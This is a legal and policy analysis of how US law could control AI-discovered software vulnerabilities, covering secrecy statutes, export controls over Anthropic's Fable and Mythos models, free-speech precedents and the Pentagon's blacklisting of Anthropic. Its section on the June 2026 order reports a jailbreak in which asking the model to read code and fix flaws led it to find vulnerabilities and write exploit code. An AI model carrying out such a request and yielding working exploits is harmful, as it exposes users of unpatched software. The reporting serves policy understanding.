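| What is secret | All data on atomic weapons and on making or using nuclear material | All information on how to find or use an unpatched flaw in listed software |
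| When secrecy begins | When anyone creates the data | When a person or a model identifies the flaw |
| When it ends | When officials declassify the data | When officials release the information, or a patch appears |
| Who may know | People the government has authorised | The software's maker and others who must fix or protect it |
| Crime | Disclosure with reason to expect harm | The same |
| Injunction | The attorney general can ask a court | The same |

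Such a law would require a developer with thousands of findings to keep all of them secret, including those the government had never heard of, which ordinary classification can't do. Officials still wouldn't receive the findings unless Congress also copied the Atomic Energy Act's reporting duty. That act requires anyone who makes an invention or discovery useful in producing or using nuclear material or atomic energy to send the government a full description within 180 days, unless they describe it in a patent application by then.

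Some people have suggested nuclear-style secrecy for AI itself. Investor Marc Andreessen said in December 2024 that Biden administration officials had told him the government could classify the mathematics behind AI, as it had once classified areas of physics. His claim rests on his recollection of a private meeting. Earlier that year, a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, commissioned by the State Department, urged the government to consider outlawing publication of the weights of powerful models. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that AI laboratories should guard their key research as closely as nuclear secrets, and predicted that the work would move into secure government facilities. These ideas all concern how to build powerful models, and none would restrict what a model's owner says about flaws in other people's software.

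### Flaws in products that people already own

Nuclear secrecy works partly because building a weapon takes more than knowledge. As Warren noted, a country with the design of a hydrogen bomb still needs a large industry to make one. Someone with a working exploit may need only a laptop to use it. A supporter of secrecy would say this makes the information more dangerous to release, and that is a good argument when the exploit is finished.

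Evidence of a software flaw, however, is in every copy of the product. Anyone can download the Linux kernel's source code, and a researcher can buy a commercial router and examine it. A secrecy law could forbid people to discuss flaws they find in their own devices, but it couldn't remove the flaws. In 1979 the government tried to protect a design that it had kept in its own laboratories, and it still lost control of it within months.

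The law would also have to define what it covers. "Data on atomic weapons" is a fairly clear category, but a software bug often looks harmless until somebody works out how to exploit it, so a volunteer who posts an ordinary crash report might disclose a secret without knowing it. Under the "reason to believe" test, the volunteer probably wouldn't be guilty of a crime, but companies would have an incentive to stop discussing bugs in public.

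### Telling the people who can fix it

The government can keep a bomb design secret for decades without making anyone less safe, but keeping a software flaw secret from the software's maker leaves everyone who uses the software exposed. A workable law would therefore have to let whoever finds a flaw tell the maker.

That exception would have to be very wide. Most of the volunteers who maintain open-source software have no security clearance and couldn't easily get one. One flaw in a shared library can affect thousands of products from different makers. Hospitals and utilities may need a warning before a patch exists so that they can disconnect vulnerable machines. A law that let all these people know about a flaw would resemble coordinated disclosure with criminal penalties, while one that required clearances would keep most maintainers from learning of flaws in their own code.

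Patching a flaw also reveals it. Attackers routinely compare the old and new versions of a program to see what a patch changed, and open-source projects publish the change. A law that kept flaws secret after patching would mainly keep users who are slow to patch from learning why they should install the update.

### How soon others find the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret is useful only until somebody else finds it. Before AI models could search for flaws well, researchers disagreed about how long that took. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits using records from a private group that developed them. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile each year, and that an exploit and its flaw survived 6.9 years on average.

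In *Taking Stock*, published the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reached a much higher figure. They examined more than 4,300 flaws in software such as Chrome, Firefox and Android, and estimated that 15% to 20% were discovered independently at least twice within a year.

The two studies measured different things. RAND's exploits came from skilled specialists who wanted flaws that would last, while the other study relied largely on flaws that researchers had reported to software makers, often after many people had searched the same code with similar tools. Neither study could count rediscoveries that spies or criminals kept secret, so both probably underestimate the true rate of rediscovery.

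At 20% a year, outsiders would find 12 of the example's 60 open-source flaws in the first year and half of them in about three years. At RAND's rate, they would find three or four in the first year and take about 12 years to find half. An official in 2017 could therefore defend keeping a few carefully chosen flaws secret for a long time. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD suggests that some would have stayed undiscovered for decades.

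AI models have weakened that defence, but the 2026 evidence does not establish a new annual rate of rediscovery. In Anthropic's rediscovery test, the number of old bugs the models found rose from one to fifteen in about a year. That shows how fast the ability is growing, but not how often two companies will find the same flaw, as two firms did with the PHP bug.

How quickly rivals catch up also matters. Seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI was claiming large numbers of findings of its own in Firefox and the Linux kernel. This shows how soon a second developer can search widely used code on a similar scale, though not that the two companies' models find the same flaws. Freely downloadable models may not be far behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that they trailed the best closed models by about three months on average.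 Epoch measured general ability, so the gap in finding flaws could be longer.

An American secrecy law also wouldn't stop a foreign company from searching the same public code with its own model. Warren could point out that only five countries had built a hydrogen bomb in 26 years. If a rival model can find a flaw within months, a criminal ban on discussing it would protect users for little longer than the 30 days that Anthropic will soon give software makers to fix a serious flaw.

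## Can export controls stop findings, or the model that produces them, from being shared?

Export controls can stop a company from sharing an AI model, at least for a while. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use two of its models, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer worldwide. The department withdrew the controls 18 days later, before a court had decided whether they were lawful.

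Findings would be harder to control. Commerce's rule on hacking tools doesn't apply to people who report a flaw to someone who can fix it, and the export regulations don't cover published information. The department could try to get around the rule's limits with another private letter, but that would restrict what Americans tell foreigners about flaws, and one appeals court has held that the First Amendment protects even source code. Unlike the secrecy laws, export controls also leave a company free to tell other Americans what it knows.

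### What the export law lets officials do

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018. It covers goods, software and technology, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. Most items on the bureau's control list have both civilian and military uses. The act has no expiry date, unlike the Defense Production Act and the 2015 information-sharing act.

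In this law, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use a product or software, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A company can therefore export technology in an email or a phone call.

The law also applies inside the United States. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Citizens, permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreign nationals, but an engineer on a work visa does.

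The Commerce Department usually works from public lists of controlled items and of foreign buyers it distrusts, but it can also single out one company. Title 50 of the U.S. Code lets the commerce secretary tell people "individually by specific notice" that they need a licence, in what lawyers call an is-informed letter. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The department doesn't publish the letters, though it often follows them with a public rule. Anyone who wilfully breaks an export control risks up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

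### The rule on hacking tools

In October 2021 Commerce issued a rule on "intrusion software", which took effect the following March. The rule defines this as software designed to evade a computer's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and to extract or alter data or make a program run instructions supplied from outside. Many exploits fit that definition.

The rule controls products that create, deliver or direct intrusion software, such as a platform that sends an exploit to someone's phone and then operates the phone remotely. It doesn't control the intrusion software itself. It does control the technology for developing intrusion software, which could include a finding that explains how to exploit a flaw.

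The rule has these exclusions because security researchers objected to an earlier version. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, added intrusion software to its list in 2013. When Commerce proposed an American version of the control in 2015, researchers protested that they might need a licence to report a bug to a foreign company. The department dropped the proposal, and American negotiators persuaded the other members to add exclusions in 2017.

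Under the 2021 rule, the controls on technology don't apply to "vulnerability disclosure" (reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them) or to "cyber incident response" (exchanging information needed to deal with an attack). An American developer can therefore email a finding to a volunteer in Germany who maintains the affected code, but couldn't rely on these exclusions to sell it to a foreign exploit broker.

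A separate exemption for published information covers more. Advisories on public websites, talks at open conferences, the source code of open-source projects, and articles sent to an editor or reviewer with the intention of publishing them fall outside the export regulations.

It is unclear whether the rule could cover an AI model that writes exploits. The rule applies to software "specially designed or modified" to create intrusion software, and the developer of a general model could argue that its model doesn't qualify because it also writes essays and accounting programs. That argument would be weaker for a developer that retrained a model to write exploits for security testers. Commerce didn't rely on this rule in June 2026.

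### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Both use the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, had extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing could use it to look for software flaws.

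Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It required a licence to export the models to any destination or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night and left its other models running.

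The order was written. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) refers to a letter, and a US official confirmed that Commerce had sent one, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's first account can suggest otherwise because it describes the evidence as verbal. Officials had told the company about a possible jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. An oral order could also have been valid, because the regulations let officials give this kind of notice orally if they follow up in writing within two working days.

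Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Reuters (2026), which saw a copy, reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, whose prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had earlier described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

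Anthropic then found that many less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's comparison was fair without seeing the government's results.

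Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day.

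Lutnick said that in return Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Anthropic's own list of commitments added early access to new models, computing power for government research and participation in the vulnerability clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. Some of this continued existing work, so the letter may not have prompted all of it. But Anthropic publicly promised to join the clearinghouse, which is supposed to be voluntary, on the day the government lifted the controls.

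### What the critics objected to

Anthropic complied but said a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It agreed that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that Congress has set out in law and that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June, including whether other models on the market had the same ability, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and who would decide when to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in February.

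Kessler later acknowledged that other departments hadn't reviewed the letter, as they do licence applications, and said this wasn't required. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Executive Order 14409 doesn't stop Commerce from using the export act this way.

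OpenAI faced the same pressure. At the White House's request, it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, but said it didn't want this to become the long-term default (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

### Is using a model an export?

When the order arrived, outside lawyers had to guess its legal basis. Just Security thought the Export Control Reform Act was the most likely one, and Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, confirmed this. Mayer Brown identifies two grounds in the letter.

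Section 4817 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code lets Commerce control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It covers technology that officials have identified through a process with a notice and comment period, but Fable was three days old. Commerce could answer that the section also allows interim controls and gives "informing a person that a license is required" as an example. Interim controls would be of little use in an emergency if officials had to finish the full process first.

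The other ground is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worry, but it found no precedent for using this regulation to restrict every foreigner. The government could reply that a Chinese agency can open an account from anywhere, so a ban on a few countries would be easy to evade. That might justify restricting anonymous foreign users, but it is a poor reason to stop an identified customer's staff in Canada.

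A more basic objection is that using a model may not be an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users send a prompt and get an answer without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and the bureau explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology isn't a release. The bureau also told companies in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests the bureau didn't already have it. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt.

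Commerce's best reply is to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay responds with the rule on compiled programs, the machine-readable versions that computers run. An expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from a compiled program, yet the regulations don't treat showing the compiled program to a foreign national as a deemed export.

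The critics seem right about ordinary users. The department had a stronger case for restricting Anthropic's foreign engineers who handle the weights, since anyone with a copy of the weights has the whole model. The Biden administration wrote a rule to control exports of model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. The June letter was legally weak but worked immediately, because a company threatened with criminal penalties will turn off a product before arguing about the law.

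### What defenders lost

A control on a model also stops people from using it to find and fix flaws. A defender would ask Fable to read code and repair it, and Amazon got around the safeguards by asking for the same thing. A company that was checking its software with Fable had to stop on 12 June, even if it was halfway through testing a patch. The Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 for two weeks or more. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for the programme's foreign partners.

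If Anthropic's tests were right, the shutdown hindered attackers less, because they could find the same flaws with models that were still available. But Anthropic's rediscovery test suggests that stronger models find flaws that weaker ones miss. For those flaws, a pause could delay attackers as well as defenders. The benefit of that delay depends on whether defenders would have used the time to patch, and maintainers already have far more reports than they can handle.

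The exemption of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 for organisations that defend critical infrastructure. A list of approved organisations is a reasonable way to protect banks and power companies, but it will probably leave out the volunteers abroad who maintain the open-source code those organisations run.

### Could the same power reach the findings?

Commerce's letter restricted models, but the department could try sending a similar letter about findings. In the example of 100 findings, such a letter might require the developer to get a licence before sharing any of its unpatched findings with a foreign person. The table compares this letter with the 2021 rule.

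| What the developer does | Under the 2021 rule | Under the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a flaw privately to a maintainer in Germany | No licence | Licence |
| Shows a finding to its own engineer on a work visa, who is helping to get it fixed | No licence | Licence |
| Sells an attack platform to the Chinese police | Licence | Licence under the 2021 rule |
| Publishes the finding on its website | No licence | Probably no licence |

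The government would have an easier legal argument than it had in June. A finding is information that someone needs to write an exploit or repair a program, so it probably counts as technology. The developer would release a finding by letting a foreigner read it, which avoids the argument about potential access. A Harvard Law Review essay mentions law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that each of a model's answers might be controlled technology. The essay's objection that future answers don't exist yet wouldn't apply to the 100 findings, which already exist.

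The exclusion for vulnerability disclosure wouldn't necessarily protect the developer, because it limits only what is on the control list, and an is-informed letter can cover items that aren't on the list. Officials would still have to determine that there was an unacceptable risk of the findings reaching military intelligence, but they could easily do that for an unpatched flaw in a widely used operating system. The developer could argue that Commerce's rule treats reports to maintainers as safe, and that the department shouldn't reverse this judgment in a private letter. A judge might find that persuasive, if the developer could get the case into court.

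The letter would most disrupt the reporting of the 60 open-source findings. Many maintainers use pseudonyms, and some projects discuss flaws on mailing lists with members in a dozen countries. The developer couldn't check everyone's nationality, just as Anthropic couldn't check its users', so it would probably stop reporting to all maintainers, including Americans. It could still report the 20 flaws in commercial products to their American makers. Because the letter would be addressed only to the developer, a maker's foreign engineers could probably work on the fix.

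The exemption for published information creates a bad incentive. The developer might be free to announce a flaw to the world but not to warn one German volunteer in private, although coordinated disclosure relies on a private warning before publication. Commerce could remove the exemption for exploits, and it has already limited the exemption for encryption software and for files that 3-D printers can use to make guns. Title 50 of the U.S. Code would require it to notify two congressional committees before making such a change.

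The export act could also help officials obtain findings. It lets Commerce demand information necessary to carry out the act, and inspect or seize items "in any form" that are under its controls. The department could plausibly ask what kinds of flaws a model finds before deciding whether to restrict it. As with section 705 of the Defense Production Act, it is harder to see why the department would need the steps that reproduce each flaw. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so its records may contain customers' recent findings when a demand arrives.

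### Source code as speech

The main court cases on export controls and speech come from the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption software much like a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle and its source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995.

In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. She held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline for a decision and offered no adequate way to challenge a refusal in court. She limited the ruling to source code. The dissenting judge thought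 source code was mainly a tool for controlling a machine.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion that September so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the rehearing never took place. Lawyers can still use Fletcher's reasoning, but the decision doesn't bind any court.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) does have force as a precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing the code but would need a licence to export it electronically. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Because code also makes computers perform tasks, the court called for a less demanding test than the one for ordinary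 censorship. The government has to show that a control serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back to the trial judge because the rules had changed, so it never decided whether the encryption controls passed this test.

A finding written in English is more clearly speech than Junger's programs were. A ban on telling a maintainer about it would be hard to justify even under the easier test, because the ban would leave American users exposed too. The government would have a much better case for restricting a working exploit, particularly if the developer meant to give it to someone who had no part in fixing the flaw. Fletcher's complaint about procedure applies strongly to is-informed letters, which officials can issue without a public standard or a deadline for lifting them.

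Neither case gives much guidance on access to a model. Anthropic could argue that Fable's answers are speech that customers have a right to receive, but letting someone use a program is less like publishing than posting its source code is.

### The emergency powers act and informational materials

The president could also try the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis for most American financial sanctions. After declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the president can block transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest. Treasury sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But an American company's own unshared finding generally involves no foreign interest, so the act offers little basis for seizing it.

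Under section 1702(b) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the president also can't use the act to regulate the export of "any information or informational materials", in any format and whether or not the exchange is commercial. Another clause protects personal communications that don't transfer anything of value. The developer would do better to rely on the exemption for informational materials, because a broker would pay a lot for some bug reports, even if the developer shares them for free.

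The text of the Export Control Reform Act suggests that this exemption limits export controls as well as sanctions, although Harvard Law Review treats it as a limit on sanctions only. Section 4813(b) bars officials from using the act to control any item that section 1702(b) protects, with an exception for some presidential determinations about donated goods. On a literal reading, Commerce couldn't stop a developer from sending a written finding to anyone abroad.

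A court probably wouldn't accept that reading without limits, since it would also exempt blueprints for missile parts, which the export act plainly covers. The exemption has an exception for information controlled under two older export provisions, but Congress repealed both in 2018. The government would argue that the exception now extends to equivalent controls under the new act. A developer could answer that Congress copied the exemption into the new act without updating the exception. Either way, the exemption fits a finished finding better than access to a model, because sanctions officials have long read it as protecting material that already exists, and a model generates its answers on request.

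### Getting an export decision before a judge

Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down decisions that are arbitrary or exceed an agency's authority. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from that law, including its provisions on court review. So even if Commerce skipped the notice and comment period for emerging technologies, a company couldn't challenge it with the usual kind of lawsuit.

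A company can still bring a constitutional claim, or argue that officials acted entirely outside the power Congress gave them. The Supreme Court warned in 2025 that the second argument rarely succeeds. The regulations also allow some appeals within Commerce, but that would have been a poor remedy for a letter the secretary had signed himself.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its legal software on Fable and has employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June. It argued that the letter went beyond what the export act and the emergency powers act allow, and that Fable and its answers were informational materials, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

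A week later Lutnick withdrew the controls, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to decide. It made that argument in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (W.D. Tex. 2023), a dispute over the 3-D gun files, after the State Department had stopped regulating their export. Legion could reply that officials can't avoid a ruling by withdrawing an order they could issue again, and it could quote Kessler's remark about the tools still at his disposal.

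## What could a court stop, and how fast?

A federal judge can temporarily block a government order within a day or two, but only if someone asks and shows that the order is probably unlawful. A company holding vulnerability findings would have a strong case against an order that no statute authorizes, and a stronger one against an order not to warn the maker of a flawed product. Its case against a demand for existing records would be much weaker.

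Even a good case usually takes weeks to win. After the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026, the company waited 27 days for its first favourable ruling. It lost in a different court in September and was still litigating in late November. Officials can copy a vulnerability finding in minutes, so a ruling a month later may protect very little.

### When the president acts without a statute

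In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were preparing to strike. President Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had rejected a similar power when it rewrote labour law in 1947. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3 in *Youngstown*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's role as commander in chief didn't let him seize private property at home to keep factories running.

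Lawyers now rely mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result and sorted presidential actions into three categories. When Congress has authorised an action, the president's power is at its greatest. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends on the circumstances. When he acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress can't limit. Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had provided other ways to handle strikes.

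If officials ordered the developer in the example to hand over its 60 open-source findings without citing a statute, the developer would argue that Congress considered this subject in 2015 and chose voluntary sharing. That argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the 2015 act's ban on compulsion limits only that act, so a judge might put the demand in the zone of twilight. The president would have a weaker case for demanding the 15 customer sessions, since Congress has specified how the government must obtain stored communications.

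The government's best precedent is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To free American hostages, the president had agreed to suspend Americans' lawsuits against Iran. No statute expressly let him do so, but the Supreme Court upheld the suspension, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. Presidents have also long kept military weaknesses secret, and a judge might accept that a flaw in a fighter jet belongs to that tradition, but presidents have no comparable record of taking private reports about web browsers.

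### When the statute is vague

Officials will normally cite a statute, and the dispute will be over how much it allows. Under the major questions doctrine, courts look for clear authorisation from Congress before they allow the executive branch a power of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in 2022 to reject a plan to cut power plants' carbon emissions. Since 2024, judges have also interpreted ambiguous statutes without deferring to the agencies that enforce them.

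The Court returned to the subject on 20 February 2026 in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. President Trump had used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets presidents "regulate" imports in an emergency, to put tariffs on goods from most of the world. Six justices held that a power to regulate imports doesn't include a power to tax them, but they split over the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on it and made no exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to rule out the tariffs. Justice Kavanaugh, who dissented with two colleagues, argued that the doctrine shouldn't apply in foreign affairs.

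No majority has settled whether the doctrine limits national security statutes. A developer fighting an order under the Defense Production Act could more safely cite the tariff case for its close reading of the statute's words. If "regulate" doesn't include taxing, "allocate" probably doesn't include forbidding someone to report a bug.

The size of the demand matters too. An order for one company's 60 findings has little economic significance. The doctrine would fit much better if officials ordered every AI developer to submit every flaw its models find, especially under a clause from 1950 that nobody had used that way. The government would reply that Congress wrote the act broadly because it couldn't predict the next emergency. It made much the same argument for the tariffs, and six justices rejected it.

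### Orders to keep quiet

In June 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers. The Supreme Court refused, six to three, in *New York Times v. United States*. In a short unsigned opinion, it applied a "heavy presumption" against any prior restraint. Lawyers usually take the test from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, who would have allowed a ban only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

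The government could meet Stewart's test if, for example, a developer planned to publish a working exploit for unpatched hospital equipment, because criminals could use it the same day. But AI developers have promised to report flaws privately first, so an official who wanted to keep a flaw secret would more likely have to forbid the developer from telling the product's maker. The government would then have to show that the warning itself would cause the damage, even though its main effect would be to get the flaw fixed.

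A court would also have to decide whether the finding is speech. A written report almost certainly is, since the Supreme Court treated even pharmacies' prescription records as speech in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). An exploit is a harder case. Developers could rely on the reasoning in *Bernstein*, the encryption ruling that the Ninth Circuit withdrew. The government would cite *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which the federal appeals court in New York upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges agreed that code is speech but concluded that the ban targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

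The government's strongest recent precedent on deference is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had ordered the app's Chinese owner to sell its American business or see the app banned. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before it took effect. The justices assumed the law burdened speech but applied a fairly lenient test because its purpose had nothing to do with what people said on the app. That purpose was to stop China from getting data on some 170 million American users. The justices also gave "substantial respect" to the government's judgment about future threats.

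Officials could cite the TikTok case to defend a ban on sending exploits to a hostile country. A developer would answer that Congress wrote the TikTok law to address a specific foreign threat, while a ban on reporting bugs restricts particular information regardless of who receives it. The developer's argument is stronger than the government's when the recipient maintains the flawed code, but weaker when the recipient is a foreign exploit broker.

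### Orders to hand something over

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak, but judges rarely apply that limit to a subpoena for existing documents. A company can't invoke the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. The developer would therefore have little constitutional protection for a report already in its files, unless the demand was unreasonably broad.

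A developer would have a better case if officials made it write something new. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation. A developer ordered to assess the danger of each flaw could cite that ruling. The government would answer that California demanded opinions on political controversies, while a severity rating is technical. But Claude and the maintainers often disagree about severity. Apple argued in 2016 that an order to write code was compelled speech, but the San Bernardino case ended before the judge could rule on that argument.

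The Fourth Amendment gives companies a more practical protection. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made hotels show their guest registers to police on the spot. It held that a business must generally have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review such a demand before it can be penalized for refusing. An official who demanded 60 findings by midnight and threatened prosecution would probably violate that rule, unless an emergency justified the deadline.

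### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. In February, Hegseth threatened either to use the Defense Production Act or to exclude Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday the 27th to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, and Amodei publicly refused on the 26th.

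At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. That evening the company complained that neither the Pentagon nor the White House had contacted it directly about the state of the talks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026).

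Officials wrote down their reasons afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, produced a four-page risk memo on Monday. Hegseth made the formal decision on Tuesday, and the company received notice on Wednesday 4 March. Anthropic told the appeals court that it didn't receive the written determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued (Anthropic, 2026).

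Hegseth relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security computer systems if an adversary might sabotage them. Section 4713 of Title 41, from a 2018 law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing, also allows exclusions, but a company must challenge them in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of notice (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in San Francisco and one in Washington.

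On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation. She left the Pentagon free to switch to another AI supplier by lawful means.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), three D.C. Circuit judges refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered the case. They didn't decide whether the designation was lawful. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military purchasing during a war. They accepted that Anthropic had raised substantial challenges and agreed to hear the case quickly.

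Anthropic then asked the Pentagon to withdraw the designation. The Pentagon reaffirmed it on 3 June, and Anthropic filed a second petition against that decision (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The judges had already heard oral argument on 19 May, but they combined the two petitions in June and took further briefs until August (docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

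In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" in his post, the penalties came a day after Amodei's public refusal, and Michael had complained in a memo about the company's hostility in the press. The security explanation didn't persuade her, because the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, and Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close". She also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand, and that Hegseth couldn't forbid contractors to deal with it on unrelated work.

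Anthropic argued under *Youngstown* that the president had no authority to order every agency to stop using Claude, but Judge Lin held that it hadn't shown this. The president has more authority to decide what agencies buy than to take over what a company owns.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary. He reasoned that the 2018 law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

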